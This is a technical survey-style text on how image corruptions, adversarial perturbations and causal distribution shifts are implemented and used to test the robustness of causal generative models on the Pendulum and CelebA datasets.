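In a real photograph, the size of the disk depends on how far an object is from the plane of focus, so a face can be sharp while the wall behind it is blurred. As with fog, the function has no distance information, so it blurs everything equally. Depth-aware corruptions are meant to vary the blur with distance.

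The function also applies blur at a later stage than a camera does. A lens blurs the light before the sensor records it, so the sensor's grain stays sharp in an out-of-focus photograph, whereas the function blurs the finished picture, including the grain. This matters for the CelebA photographs but not for Pendulum's drawings, which have no grain.

The function also makes very bright objects too dim when it blurs them. Suppose a lamp one pixel wide is ten times as bright as the sensor can record, so the file stores it as 1, the maximum. A real lens that spread this light evenly over 29 pixels would give each a value of about 0.34. The function spreads only the stored 1, giving each about 0.03.

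Motion blur imitates a camera that moves during the exposure. Its kernel is a line at a random angle, and the weights along the line follow a normal curve. Higher severity lengthens the line and flattens the curve. At severity 1, the weight at the end of the line is less than 1% of the weight in the middle, and at severity 5 it is 41%. A camera moving at a steady speed would instead give equal weights along the line, and a shaking hand would trace a curved path.

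Motion blur removes detail along its direction but keeps much of the detail perpendicular to it. Blur along a shadow obscures where the shadow ends, while blur across it mainly makes the shadow thicker and paler. The function draws a new angle for each image, so the same severity can hide the shadow's length in one image and leave it readable in another.

The result also depends on the software. YAMLE and the PyPI package *imagecorruptions*, which extends the functions to images of any size, both replace the original motion blur to avoid using Wand, an external image library. YAMLE's version blurs along a line within 45 degrees of vertical, so it smears a shadow that lies flat along the ground more across its length than along it. Researchers who report motion blur at severity 3 should therefore also name the code they used.

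### Zoom blur and frosted glass blur

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe zoom blur as the effect of a camera moving rapidly towards an object. Mu and Gilmer describe it as an increase in focal length during the exposure, which means zooming in with the lens. Mu and Gilmer's description fits better because the blur function enlarges everything equally, as a zooming lens does, whereas an approaching camera enlarges nearby objects more than distant ones.

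The code enlarges the image in small steps, crops each copy to the original size, and averages the copies with the original. The blur grows with distance from the centre of the image, so no single kernel describes it. The centre stays in place, and a point 30 pixels from it smears over about 3 pixels at severity 1 and 9 pixels at severity 5.

The smear always runs outwards. At severity 5, the middle of that point's smear is about 4 pixels further from the centre than the original point. The stored labels still describe the scene at the start of the exposure, so an encoder that located a shadow by the middle of its smear would place it too far from the centre. In this respect, zoom blur is more like a small geometric change than defocus is.

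Frosted glass scatters light, so neighbouring points of a scene seem to change places. To imitate this, the function smooths the image with a Gaussian kernel, swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen one nearby, in one or more passes, and then smooths the image again. Swapping makes edges ragged and can break a thin line such as the pendulum's rod into pieces, but it barely changes the average colour of a small area. The smoothing width rises with every severity level, but the number of passes goes up and down.

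Implementations also differ in how they swap pixels. The original loop, which YAMLE keeps in its source as a comment, goes through the pixels one after another. In a colour image, the first half of each swap overwrites the value needed for the second half, so the pixel takes its neighbour's colour, the neighbour stays as it was, and the pixel's own colour is lost. YAMLE carries out all the swaps of a pass at once to save time. It copies the values first, so a single swap works as intended, but when two swaps involve the same pixel, one value may appear twice and another may vanish.

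Real frosted glass has a fixed texture, so light passing through the same spot always bends the same way, whereas the function draws new random swaps for every image. Real glass also blurs distant objects more, so a hand pressed against it looks fairly sharp while a person standing behind it is only a patch of colour. The function blurs everything in the picture as if it were equally far behind the glass.

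## How weather effects and digital distortions are applied

ImageNet-C classes four of the remaining corruptions as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four as digital (contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression). These have less in common than the noises or the blurs do. Snow, frost and fog add a layer over the image, brightness and contrast change its shades, and elastic transformation moves its pixels.

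The constants below again come from YAMLE, which uses them for images wider than 64 pixels. The local shifts for elastic transformation are calculated from YAMLE's settings.

| Corruption | What severity controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | weight of the whitened image | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Snow | enlargement of the flakes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
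| Frost | weight of the image | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Frost | weight of the ice | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Fog | amount of cloud | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog | decay (lower means rougher cloud) | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | share of the contrast kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Elastic transformation | largest overall shift, as a share of the width | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
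| Elastic transformation | typical local shift in pixels | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixelation | share of the width kept | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

The examples use a grey shadow pixel with a value of 0.3 on a white background with a value of 1. Pendulum's background is usually white, although Shen and colleagues made it blue in some images for one experiment.

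### Snow

The snow function makes its flakes out of random noise:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel from a normal distribution.
2. Enlarge the middle of this noise, so that single pixels grow into flakes.
3. Set every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves bright specks on black.
4. Blur the specks along a line 21 or 25 pixels long to turn them into streaks.
5. Whiten the original image, then add the streaks and a second copy of them rotated by 180 degrees.

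The whitening in the last step affects every pixel, whether or not a flake lands on it. For a grey pixel it amounts to

$$x' = x + a\,(0.5x + 0.5)$$

where $a$ is the weight in the first row of the table. At severity 5, the shadow pixel rises from 0.3 to 0.59 before any flakes arrive, and every grey above about 0.63 turns white. The image therefore loses the differences between its light shades as well as whatever the streaks cover.

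On Pendulum, most of the snow is invisible because the background is already white. The streaks show only where they cross something darker, such as the shadow or the pendulum, and there they look more like pale scratches than snowfall.

The direction of the snow streaks depends on the software. In YAMLE, they lie within 45 degrees of horizontal, because the code builds a vertical line of weights and rotates it by 45 to 135 degrees. A comment in the source describes the original line as horizontal, which would have made the streaks steep.

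### Frost

Frost stands for ice crystals on a lens or window. Its pattern comes from photographs of ice. The function picks one at random, cuts out a random piece the size of the image, and adds it:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(a\,x + b\,f)$$

Here $f$ is the ice pixel, and $a$ and $b$ are the two weights in the table. Higher severity means less of the image and more of the ice.

The weights add up to 1.35 or 1.4, so frost usually brightens the picture. At severity 5, white ice raises the shadow pixel to 0.93 and leaves the background at 1, which nearly erases the shadow. Black ice lowers them to 0.18 and 0.6, so the shadow stays clearly visible. How much of the shadow is lost therefore depends on which part of the ice covers it. At severity 1, the ice is invisible on a white background because the function adds it without dimming the image first.

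The frost effect uses very few photographs of ice. YAMLE lists six files but chooses at random from only the first five. TorchUncertainty, another robustness library, also has five, as shown in *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.frost*. Pendulum has about 7,000 images, so each photograph would be used on about 1,400 of them, cropped differently each time. A model's frost score therefore depends partly on how it handles these particular textures.

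### Fog

Fog needs a random pattern that looks like cloud, with large soft patches and smaller variations inside them. The diamond-square algorithm produces one by filling in a square grid from coarse to fine:

1. Start with values at the corners of a large square.
2. Set the centre of the square to the average of its four corners plus a random amount.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of its four nearest known points plus another random amount. Points beyond the edge of the grid wrap around to the opposite side.
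4. The grid now consists of smaller squares. Repeat on each of them with smaller random amounts until every pixel has a value.

The early rounds create the large patches and the later rounds add detail. The decay setting controls how quickly the random amounts shrink. In YAMLE's code, each round reduces their range to a quarter of its previous value at severity 1, but only to about half at severity 5, so heavier fog is also more ragged.

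The function rescales the cloud to run from 0 to 1 and mixes it with the image. If the brightest value in the image is 1, the formula is

$$x' = \frac{x + a f}{1 + a}$$

with $f$ for the cloud and $a$ for its amount. The image keeps 40% of its weight at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Under an even patch of cloud, the difference between shadow and background drops from 0.7 to 0.28 and then to 0.175.

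The shade of this cloud varies from place to place, unlike real fog, which is roughly uniform. At severity 1, the cloud leaves pixels in a drawing's white background with values anywhere between 0.4 and 1. That range is more than twice the remaining difference between shadow and background, so an encoder could mistake a dark patch of cloud for a shadow.

YAMLE's fog and frost functions fail on Pendulum's 96-pixel images. The fog function's cloud generator accepts only widths that are powers of two, and the frost function stops with an error above 64 pixels. Shrinking the images to 64 pixels lets both functions run, but the library then uses different, mostly milder constants. For example, JPEG quality 25 is severity 1 for the larger images and severity 5 at 64 pixels.

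### Brightness

Hendrycks and Dietterich include brightness because it varies with daylight. Their function converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, which is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. It adds a constant to the value, caps the result at 1 and converts the pixel back to red, green and blue. Hue and saturation stay the same, so a brown becomes a lighter brown.

At severity 5, "brightness" raises every pixel with a value of 0.5 or more to the cap. Much of the shading on a well-lit face disappears, because shading consists mostly of differences in value. Pendulum drawings lose most of their contrast, because the background is already at the cap and the shadow rises to 0.8, which shrinks the difference between them from 0.7 to 0.2.

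The brightness function turns black into mid-grey at severity 5, whereas stronger daylight would leave a perfectly black surface black, because it multiplies the light coming from each surface. Other software uses "brightness" for a different operation. *2D intensity transforms*, in the documentation for the image-processing library Kornia, describes a function whose brightness setting multiplies the image by a factor, which leaves black unchanged.

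### Why each image gets its own pattern

Snow, frost, fog and elastic transformation use a new random pattern for each image. Brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression are deterministic, so the same image at the same severity always gives the same result.

Hendrycks and Dietterich added the random element because real corruptions vary even at a fixed intensity. With a single cloud for the whole dataset, the fog test would measure a model's robustness to that particular cloud, and a dark patch in one corner would hide every shadow that fell there but none elsewhere. However, the randomness means that two researchers who run the same code get different images. TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-C fixes the random draws, so anyone who regenerates the dataset gets the same clouds.

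### Contrast

Low contrast can come from flat lighting or from an object that is close in colour to its surroundings. The function pulls every pixel towards the average of the whole image:

$$x' = c\,(x - m) + m$$

Here $m$ is the average, computed separately for red, green and blue, and $c$ is the share of the contrast kept. Every $c$ in the table is below 1, so this corruption tests only low contrast, although real images can also have too much contrast.

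Suppose the average pixel value of a Pendulum image is 0.9. At severity 1, the shadow pixel becomes 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.9) + 0.9 = 0.66, and the background pixel becomes 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.9 = 0.94. The rest of the calculation is in the table.

| Severity | Shadow | Background | Difference | Difference on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 179 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 71 |
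| 2 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.905 | 0.035 | 9 |

Subtracting one pixel from the other cancels the average, so the new difference is $c$ times the old one, whatever the rest of the picture contains.

A difference of 9 levels out of 255 is hard for a person to see, but it is still in the file. A program given $c$ and $m$ could stretch the shades back out and recover each pixel to within about 10 levels, the error that comes from rounding to whole numbers. Only details that were already faint are lost permanently. If a model fails at severity 5, the likely reason is that its encoder never learned to detect such small differences in brightness. Frost and snow, by contrast, can cover part of the picture with white, which rescaling cannot undo.

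### Elastic transformation

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe elastic transformation as stretching or contracting small regions of the image, but do not name an event that causes it. The function first moves three reference points by random amounts, then shifts, stretches and skews the whole image to match. It fills any gap at the border with a mirror image of the adjacent area, so an object near the edge can appear twice.

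The second stage shifts each pixel by its own small amount. The function draws a random number for every pixel, smooths these numbers with a Gaussian kernel and multiplies them by a constant. The smoothing makes neighbouring pixels move in similar directions, because independent shifts would only scramble the picture. The result ranges from ragged edges with a narrow kernel to gentle waves with a wide one.

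The severity levels differ in the kind of distortion as well as its strength. On a 96-pixel image, the first stage moves the reference points by up to 10 pixels in each direction at severity 1 and 19 pixels at severity 2, but by only 2 pixels at severities 3 to 5, which rely instead on fine jitter with a smoothing width of about one pixel. Severity 2 can therefore move a shadow a fifth of the way across the image, while severity 5 leaves it roughly in place but makes its outline ragged.

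Severity 2 therefore damages Pendulum's shadow-position labels far more than severity 5 does. Leaving out the high severities, a sensible precaution with fog, would keep the worst cases here and drop the milder ones.

### Pixelation and JPEG compression

Pixelation occurs when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. The function shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, then enlarges it by repeating each averaged pixel. At severity 5, an image 96 pixels wide shrinks to 24 pixels wide, so each 4 by 4 block of the original becomes a single colour.

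Thin objects also change shade depending on where they fall on the grid. A shadow two pixels wide that lies within one column of blocks gives that column a value of 0.65. If it straddles two columns, both get a value of 0.825. Two shadows that were equally dark in the clean drawing can therefore have different shades in the pixelated one.

JPEG compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. It separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at a lower resolution, and divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform then rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Adding up these patterns gives back the block, apart from tiny rounding errors.

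The main loss comes from the next step, quantization. The JPEG encoder divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step size and rounds the result to a whole number. When the file is opened, the decoder multiplies that number by the step size. At quality 7, the usual step size for the coarsest left-to-right brightness pattern is 79. A strength of 30 rounds to zero, so the pattern disappears. A strength of 60 rounds to one and comes back as 79, about a third too strong.

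JPEG generally rounds finer patterns in larger steps, so they vanish first. Lowering the quality setting enlarges all the steps, up to a limit. Heavy compression therefore removes texture, leaves ripples around sharp edges and makes the block boundaries visible. A plain white block survives because it contains only a flat tone. Much of a Pendulum drawing is plain white, which probably helps explain why JPEG compression did so little damage in the 2025 study by Benhamza and colleagues.

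### The categories are not causal kinds

The "digital" and "weather" categories do not group corruptions consistently by cause. Among the digital corruptions, contrast depends mostly on lighting, elastic transformation changes the image's geometry, and only pixelation and JPEG compression are faults of the file. Hendrycks and Dietterich explain both brightness and contrast by the light on the scene, yet they classify brightness as weather and contrast as digital.

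Later collections sort the same corruptions differently. TorchUncertainty still classes fog, frost and snow as weather, but it groups brightness with the digital corruptions under the heading "Other". *Transformations Collection*, an online catalogue of image transformations, groups brightness with contrast, and its scheme omits elastic transformation and pixelation.

The groupings also don't predict how a corruption changes the picture. The table shows, for five of the corruptions, how much of the difference between the shadow and the white background remains.

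| Corruption | ImageNet-C category | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, where no flake falls | weather | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Frost, under mid-grey ice | weather | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Fog, under even cloud | weather | 0.28 | 0.175 |
| Brightness | weather | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | digital | 0.28 | 0.035 |

The clean difference is 0.70. By this measure, contrast belongs with the weather effects, and at severity 1 it fades the shadow exactly as much as fog does. The other three digital corruptions barely change the shade of a wide shadow. An average over the "digital" category would combine a faded shadow, a displaced shadow and two slightly rough ones, so a model could get a middling score for several unrelated reasons.

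Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a diverse set of corruptions, so that progress on the benchmark would indicate progress in general. A loose grouping into categories is enough for that purpose, and they do not present it as a theory of causes. The grouping becomes a problem when someone draws a causal conclusion from it, such as "this model withstands weather". Noise is the safest category to generalize about because all four of its members disturb pixels individually, and it is the only one for which Benhamza and colleagues report a pattern across interventions.

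### Snow on a drawing, frost on a face

The snow function paints over the finished picture and leaves the light source, the eyes and the mouth as they were. Real snowfall would also change variables that the causal generative model represents. Clouds would scatter the light and soften or remove the pendulum's shadow, and a person standing in the snow might squint or close their mouth.

This keeps the stored labels correct but limits what the result means. A model that scores well under "snow" on Pendulum has handled a whitened drawing with some pale scratches, and that score does not show how it would handle footage of a real pendulum in snow.

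Frost on a CelebA face is easier to imagine, for example in a portrait taken through an icy car window. A camera focused on the face would blur the ice, which is much closer to the lens, whereas the function adds crystals as sharp as those in the original photograph of ice. Frost was the most damaging corruption for CelebA(SMILE) in the 2025 study. This suggests that the models are sensitive to bright, detailed texture over a face, which could matter as much for reflections or a patterned veil as for ice.

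## Geometric, adversarial and cause-level perturbations

The sixteen corruptions mostly change the colours of a finished image, and they do not depend on the model being tested. A researcher can also move the whole image, search for the change that most damages a particular model, or generate new data from the causes.

### Moving, turning and resizing the image

Translation, rotation and scaling change where things appear in the image. The software works backwards, finding for each position $p$ in the new image the matching position in the old one:

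$$x'(p) = x\!\left(c + \tfrac{1}{s}R^{-1}(p - c - t)\right)$$

Here $t$ is the shift, $R$ the rotation, $s$ the enlargement and $c$ the centre of the image. The matching position usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the nearest ones, which blurs the image slightly. It also has to fill any area that lay outside the original. White fill is invisible on most Pendulum images, but black fill would leave a visible strip, which is a second perturbation.

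Elastic transformation includes such moves too, but it adds local jitter, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two caused the trouble.

A shifted face keeps all four CelebA(SMILE) labels. On Pendulum, a sideways shift moves the light and the shadow, a rotation changes the pendulum's angle, and an enlargement lengthens the shadow, so the output should change too. For a shift $T$, a researcher can compare $G(T(x))$ with $T(G(x))$, the clean output shifted by the same amount. This comparison works under do(angle = 0) but fails under an intervention on light position, because the light should stay at its fixed value while the rest of the scene moves.

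Zhang and colleagues used translation to test deep CAMA, their classifier with a separate latent variable M for manipulations. They trained it on centred MNIST digits and tested it on digits shifted vertically or horizontally by increasing amounts. Deep CAMA estimates how probable an image would be under each of the ten labels and picks the label that gives the highest probability.

In some runs, they also fine-tuned the model on half of the shifted test images, without labels. They updated only the parts of the network that process M, because a shift doesn't change how a digit's identity affects its shape.

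In Zhang and colleagues' accuracy curves, deep CAMA without fine-tuning did only slightly better than an ordinary network on vertical shifts, and they do not claim that generative models are more robust in this condition. Fine-tuning on 1% of the shifted images was enough for it to do clearly better. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts neither helped nor hurt on horizontal ones, so most of the gain came from seeing the shift being tested. Benhamza and colleagues allow no fine-tuning on shifted images, so their test is harder in this respect.

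Training an ordinary network on either horizontal or vertical shifts made it worse at handling the other. In a convolutional network, which is designed to cope with shifts, training on vertical shifts reduced accuracy on horizontal ones, but training on horizontal shifts had little effect on accuracy for vertical ones. A wider network didn't solve the problem. But Deep CAMA stayed robust to vertical shifts after training on horizontal ones. A test set with only one direction of shift could miss this failure.

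### Searching for the worst small change

An adversarial perturbation is the solution to an optimization problem. For a counterfactual model $G$ and an image $x$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(G(x+\delta),\, G(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } i$$

where $d$ is a distance between images and ε limits how far any colour value can move. Without an intervention, $G(x)$ is the model's reconstruction of $x$. Kos, Fischer and Song described attacks on the reconstructions of VAEs in 2017. An attacker can also aim for a particular result, by making the output as similar as possible to a chosen target image.

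The usual methods follow the gradient, which gives the direction to move each colour value to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves any value that passes the limit back to it. If $d$ is a squared distance, its gradient is zero at the clean image because the two outputs are identical there, so the search has to start from a small random change.

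An adversarial perturbation can cause much larger errors than random noise of the same size. Suppose an encoder estimates the pendulum's angle as a weighted sum of an image's 27,648 colour values, with weights of equal size. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the errors cancel. An adversarial perturbation moves each value in the direction that makes the errors add up, so the total is about 166 times the typical random error (the square root of 27,648). The ratio will differ for real encoders, which are nonlinear, but this effect is why a model can withstand visible grain and still fail on a change too small to see.

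The worst change also depends on the intervention. Under do(angle = 0), errors in the angle disappear, so the search would favour changes that cause errors in the encoder's estimate of the light. The researcher therefore has to repeat the search for each counterfactual model.

Zhang and colleagues attacked deep CAMA with FGSM and PGD and measured its classification accuracy rather than changes in generated images. On MNIST, deep CAMA was significantly more robust than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning added 20 to 40% in accuracy. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, fine-tuning added 5 to 8%, except under PGD with ε = 0.2, which defeated the model even after fine-tuning. On clean photographs, deep CAMA was 88.85% accurate, compared with 95.60% for a convolutional network.

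Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the same adversarial images before and after fine-tuning. New images computed against the fine-tuned model might be more effective attacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that these attacks may not be valid perturbations, since the change depends on the digit and could alter its correct label.

Two other classifiers with latent variables came close to deep CAMA on vertical shifts but did much worse under PGD, so results on vertical shifts are a poor guide to adversarial robustness. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) cites earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to distribution shift either.

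A corruption score estimates the average damage from one kind of change. A successful attack shows that at least one damaging change exists, but a failed attack proves little, because the search may have missed one. Ruling out damaging changes requires a mathematical bound.

### Corruptions that cause one another

ImageNet-C applies each corruption separately, so it misses linked faults such as those of a photograph taken in poor light. Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, give every corruption a severity $\gamma_i$ and link the severities in an SCM:

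$$\gamma_i = f_i(\gamma_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, \epsilon_i)$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise term. Drenkow and Unberath rendered 10,000 scenes of simple objects for each test. The corruptions are independent in one version and form a chain in another. The chain runs in order through clouds, blur, gamma (a change to the mid-tones), lens distortion, motion blur, defocus and noise, and an image at the end has all seven.

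They tested six models that learn, without labels, to divide a scene into objects. Most of them learn by reconstructing images, as a VAE does. The score, from 0 to 100, is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the objects. The table gives results for two of the models, with severities drawn uniformly.

| Model | Clean | Noise alone | Gamma alone | End of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
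| SPAIR | 73.0 | 72.1 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| GNM | 61.0 | 58.0 | 45.5 | 44.7 |

SPAIR is better on clean images and under noise alone, but GNM is better when noise is applied at the end of the chain. This reversal was predictable from separate tests, because SPAIR already does badly under gamma, but the size of the gap was not, because it depends on how severe each fault is when it occurs with the others.

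The distribution of severities also affects the score. Under motion blur alone, SPAIR scores 47.0 with uniform severities and 31.2 with a half-normal distribution, which produces mostly mild cases but has a long tail of severe ones. Drenkow and Unberath attribute the lower score to that tail. Two studies could therefore test the same model under motion blur and report scores about 16 points apart because they sampled severities differently.

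Drenkow and Unberath also trained models on data in which each corruption appeared in about 1% of the images, and concluded that this generally reduced robustness. The evidence for that is weak. They trained only one model per condition here, although they had seen large differences between runs in their other experiments. The score of IODINE, another of the models, fell from 65 to 29 even on clean images, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of rare corruptions. SPAIR's score under gamma went the other way and more than doubled.

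They don't claim that their graphs match real cameras. The corruptions also don't depend on what is in the scene, so the graphs can't represent, for instance, a type of object that people photograph mostly in the dark.

### Changing how common a cause is

A cause-level perturbation can also change the scene itself. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, alter one or more conditional distributions and leave the others as they were. For a yes-or-no attribute $W$ with parents $Z$, they add an amount δ to the log-odds η found in the training data:

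$$P_\delta(W = 1 \mid Z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta(Z) + \delta_Z)}}$$

In one synthetic dataset of faces, 4.7% of older women are bald. Adding 0.9 to the log-odds of baldness for this group raises the share to 10.9%. A researcher can generate new faces with these proportions or reweight the existing ones. With reweighting, each image of a bald older woman gets a weight of about 2.3, and each image of an older woman with hair gets about 0.93. Reweighting needs no new images, but the estimate becomes unreliable when a few rare images receive very large weights.

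Thams and colleagues looked for the most damaging shift of a limited size. They used unshifted data to approximate a model's average error as a quadratic function of the shift, then found the shift that maximized it. To check the method, they tested a gender classifier on faces generated by CausalGAN, a causal generative model trained on CelebA.

The shift had 31 components and a Euclidean length of at most 2. The worst shift found lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one example, the chosen shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. With a length limit of 8, the average drop was 23%.

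In that experiment, the causal generative model supplied the data for testing a classifier. Testing a causal generative model in this way requires a different score from the one Benhamza and colleagues use. If most Pendulum images in the shifted set have the light on the left, most of the correct outputs under do(angle = 0) will too, so the clean and shifted outputs would differ even for a perfect model. The researcher should instead compare each output with the correct counterfactual, which Pendulum's program can draw, and check whether the errors grow under the shift.

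Thams and colleagues note that their method covers changes in the relations between attributes but does not immediately extend to changes in how images look when the attributes stay the same. The sixteen corruptions mostly change how images look without changing their attributes, so the two methods complement each other.

### Changing which causes occur together

Models often rely on features that merely correlate with the right answer. In CelebA, few men are blond, so a classifier for blond hair can learn to use gender as a shortcut. Researchers expose this by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of hair color and gender and reporting the lowest accuracy.

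Li and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which pick the class under which the input is most probable, as deep CAMA does. The generative classifiers used diffusion models for images and a language model for text, and none used a causal graph. The table shows accuracy in percent. Waterbirds contains images of birds on land and water backgrounds, and CivilComments contains online comments.

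| Dataset | Ordinary, usual test | Generative, usual test | Ordinary, worst group | Generative, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers do better on the worst group in all three datasets, but on CivilComments they lose almost 11 points on the usual test. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class reached 68.9%, nearly the same result as the generative classifier.

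Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the generative classifier having to account for the whole input, whereas an ordinary classifier can stop improving once the shortcut works for most of its training examples. In a simplified dataset with a reliable main feature and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, a linear generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples. When the researchers made the main feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both tests.

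It is an open question whether this advantage extends to the counterfactual images of CausalVAE or DEAR. Gender and smile are correlated in CelebA(SMILE), so a researcher could do a basic check by scoring the counterfactuals separately for each of the four combinations of the two, using the existing photographs and labels.

### Graded shifts without named causes

If a dataset has no labelled causes, a generative model can still produce a controlled shift. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. It takes training images from one region of the space of possible lists and test images from another, and defines the intensity of the shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region.

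In the "overlap" shift, the training region is half of a high-dimensional sphere, and the test region is the same half rotated by an angle θ. A 45-degree rotation moves a quarter of the test region outside the training region. The "extend" shift enlarges the region instead of rotating it, and the "truncation" shift increases the spread of the random numbers.

The tested classifiers lost accuracy steadily as the shifts grew, although the images still looked much the same to a person. Random changes to the training images helped, but accuracy still fell by around 10%. Doubling the amount of training data from the same region made almost no difference, but a network trained on more varied images, drawn from the whole space, was completely robust.

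The stated intensity probably understates the overlap shift. The published recipe places each list halfway between a random point and the centre of the region. In the 3,072 dimensions used for small images, nearly every random point is about 90 degrees from the centre, so nearly every list ends up about 45 degrees from it. Rotating the region by 45 degrees puts the new lists about 60 degrees from the old centre, where there is almost no training data, even though the two regions still overlap by three quarters.

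Friedman and Chowers can measure how far a test set has shifted, but they can't identify which cause changed. This is a serious limitation for a causal generative model, because the researcher can't tell whether the output should have changed too.

### Disturbing a table of numbers

Some causal models take tables of measurements instead of images. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, study maps that translate a detailed SCM into a simpler one. They test these maps by adding normally distributed noise $N$, with standard deviation σ, to a table $X$:

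$$\bar{X} = (1-\alpha)X + \alpha(X + N) = X + \alpha N$$

α is described as the fraction of shifted rows, but the formula disturbs every row, at scale ασ. With α = 0.1 and σ = 10, every value moves by about 1. If α were the fraction of shifted rows, one row in ten would move by about 10, and the average squared disturbance would be ten times as large. A method that is robust to slight noise in every row may still fail on a few extreme rows, so a researcher who copies this test should state which version the code implements.

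The two versions agree at α = 1, where every row gets the full noise. At that setting, the error on coloured digits was 22,201 for a map trained without protection and 215 for a map trained against the worst shifts within a preset distance. On a small battery-manufacturing dataset, the errors were 320 and 297, with standard deviations of about 150 and 170.

Felekis and colleagues add the noise to the finished columns as a substitute for disturbing the SCM's noise terms, but the two can have different effects. In the linear SCM from the earlier examples, each unit of angle adds 0.5 to the shadow length, so adding 0.2 to the angle's noise term also lengthens the shadow by 0.1. Adding 0.2 to the finished angle column leaves the shadow unchanged, which is more like a measurement error.

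Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of change on a synthetic table of 1,000 rows. They shifted some causes and let the effects follow, and separately shifted only the effects. Deep CAMA was much more robust than an ordinary network in both tests. This depended on giving it a roughly correct causal graph. It was still competitive when one cause and one effect were swapped in the graph, but more swaps made it significantly worse.

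### What each family needs

| Perturbation | What it can reveal beyond pixel corruptions | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Whether the model depends on where things are in the frame | A rule for how the labels and the correct output move |
| Adversarial | Small changes that random damage would almost never produce | The model's gradients, and a new search for each image and intervention |
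| Linked corruptions | Failures that appear only when faults occur together | A graph of the faults; a renderer for effects in a 3D scene |
| Changed frequency or correlation of causes | Reliance on combinations that were common in training | Labels for the causes, plus a simulator or enough examples of rare cases |
| Latent-space shift | How quickly performance falls with distance from the training data | A second generative model |
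| Contaminated table | Sensitivity to errors in the variables themselves | Numerical data; a known or estimated SCM to disturb the noise terms |

Pendulum suits most of these tests because its program can generate both the new images and the correct answers. For CelebA(SMILE), researchers who need new combinations of causes have to find suitable photographs or generate faces with another model. A generated face may not show the requested attributes, so they have to check the labels before attributing errors to the model under test.

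## Choosing a broad set without near-duplicates

A robustness score is usually an average over a set of perturbations. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a given set of corruptions. The definition doesn't specify which corruptions to include, and the same models can rank in opposite orders on two reasonable sets.

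### From 31 candidates to 15

Mu and Gilmer started MNIST-C with 31 candidate corruptions from earlier research on robustness and image processing, and used four principles to choose 15 of them.

| Principle | What it requires | How Mu and Gilmer checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality | The corruption lowers the accuracy of existing models | They measured the accuracy of convolutional networks and tuned each severity until the networks made errors |
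| Semantic preservation | A person still sees the same digit | They looked at the images |
| Realism | A model could plausibly meet the corruption in use | They named an origin for each one: the camera, the surroundings or a physical change to the digit |
| Breadth | The corruption adds something the others do not | They looked for visual duplicates and compared how the corruptions affected the tested models |

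Visual inspection is the only evidence that the corruptions preserve an image's meaning. Mu and Gilmer published random samples of one network's errors and found most of them easy for a person to classify, but they did not measure how many corrupted digits people can read. Visual inspection is probably enough for digits, but not for Pendulum, where a shift of a few pixels makes a label false even though the picture still looks right.

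The realism check relies on argument rather than measurement, and it is weakest for "Canny edges", which reduces a digit to its outlines. Mu and Gilmer count this as a physical modification, along with splashes and drawn lines.

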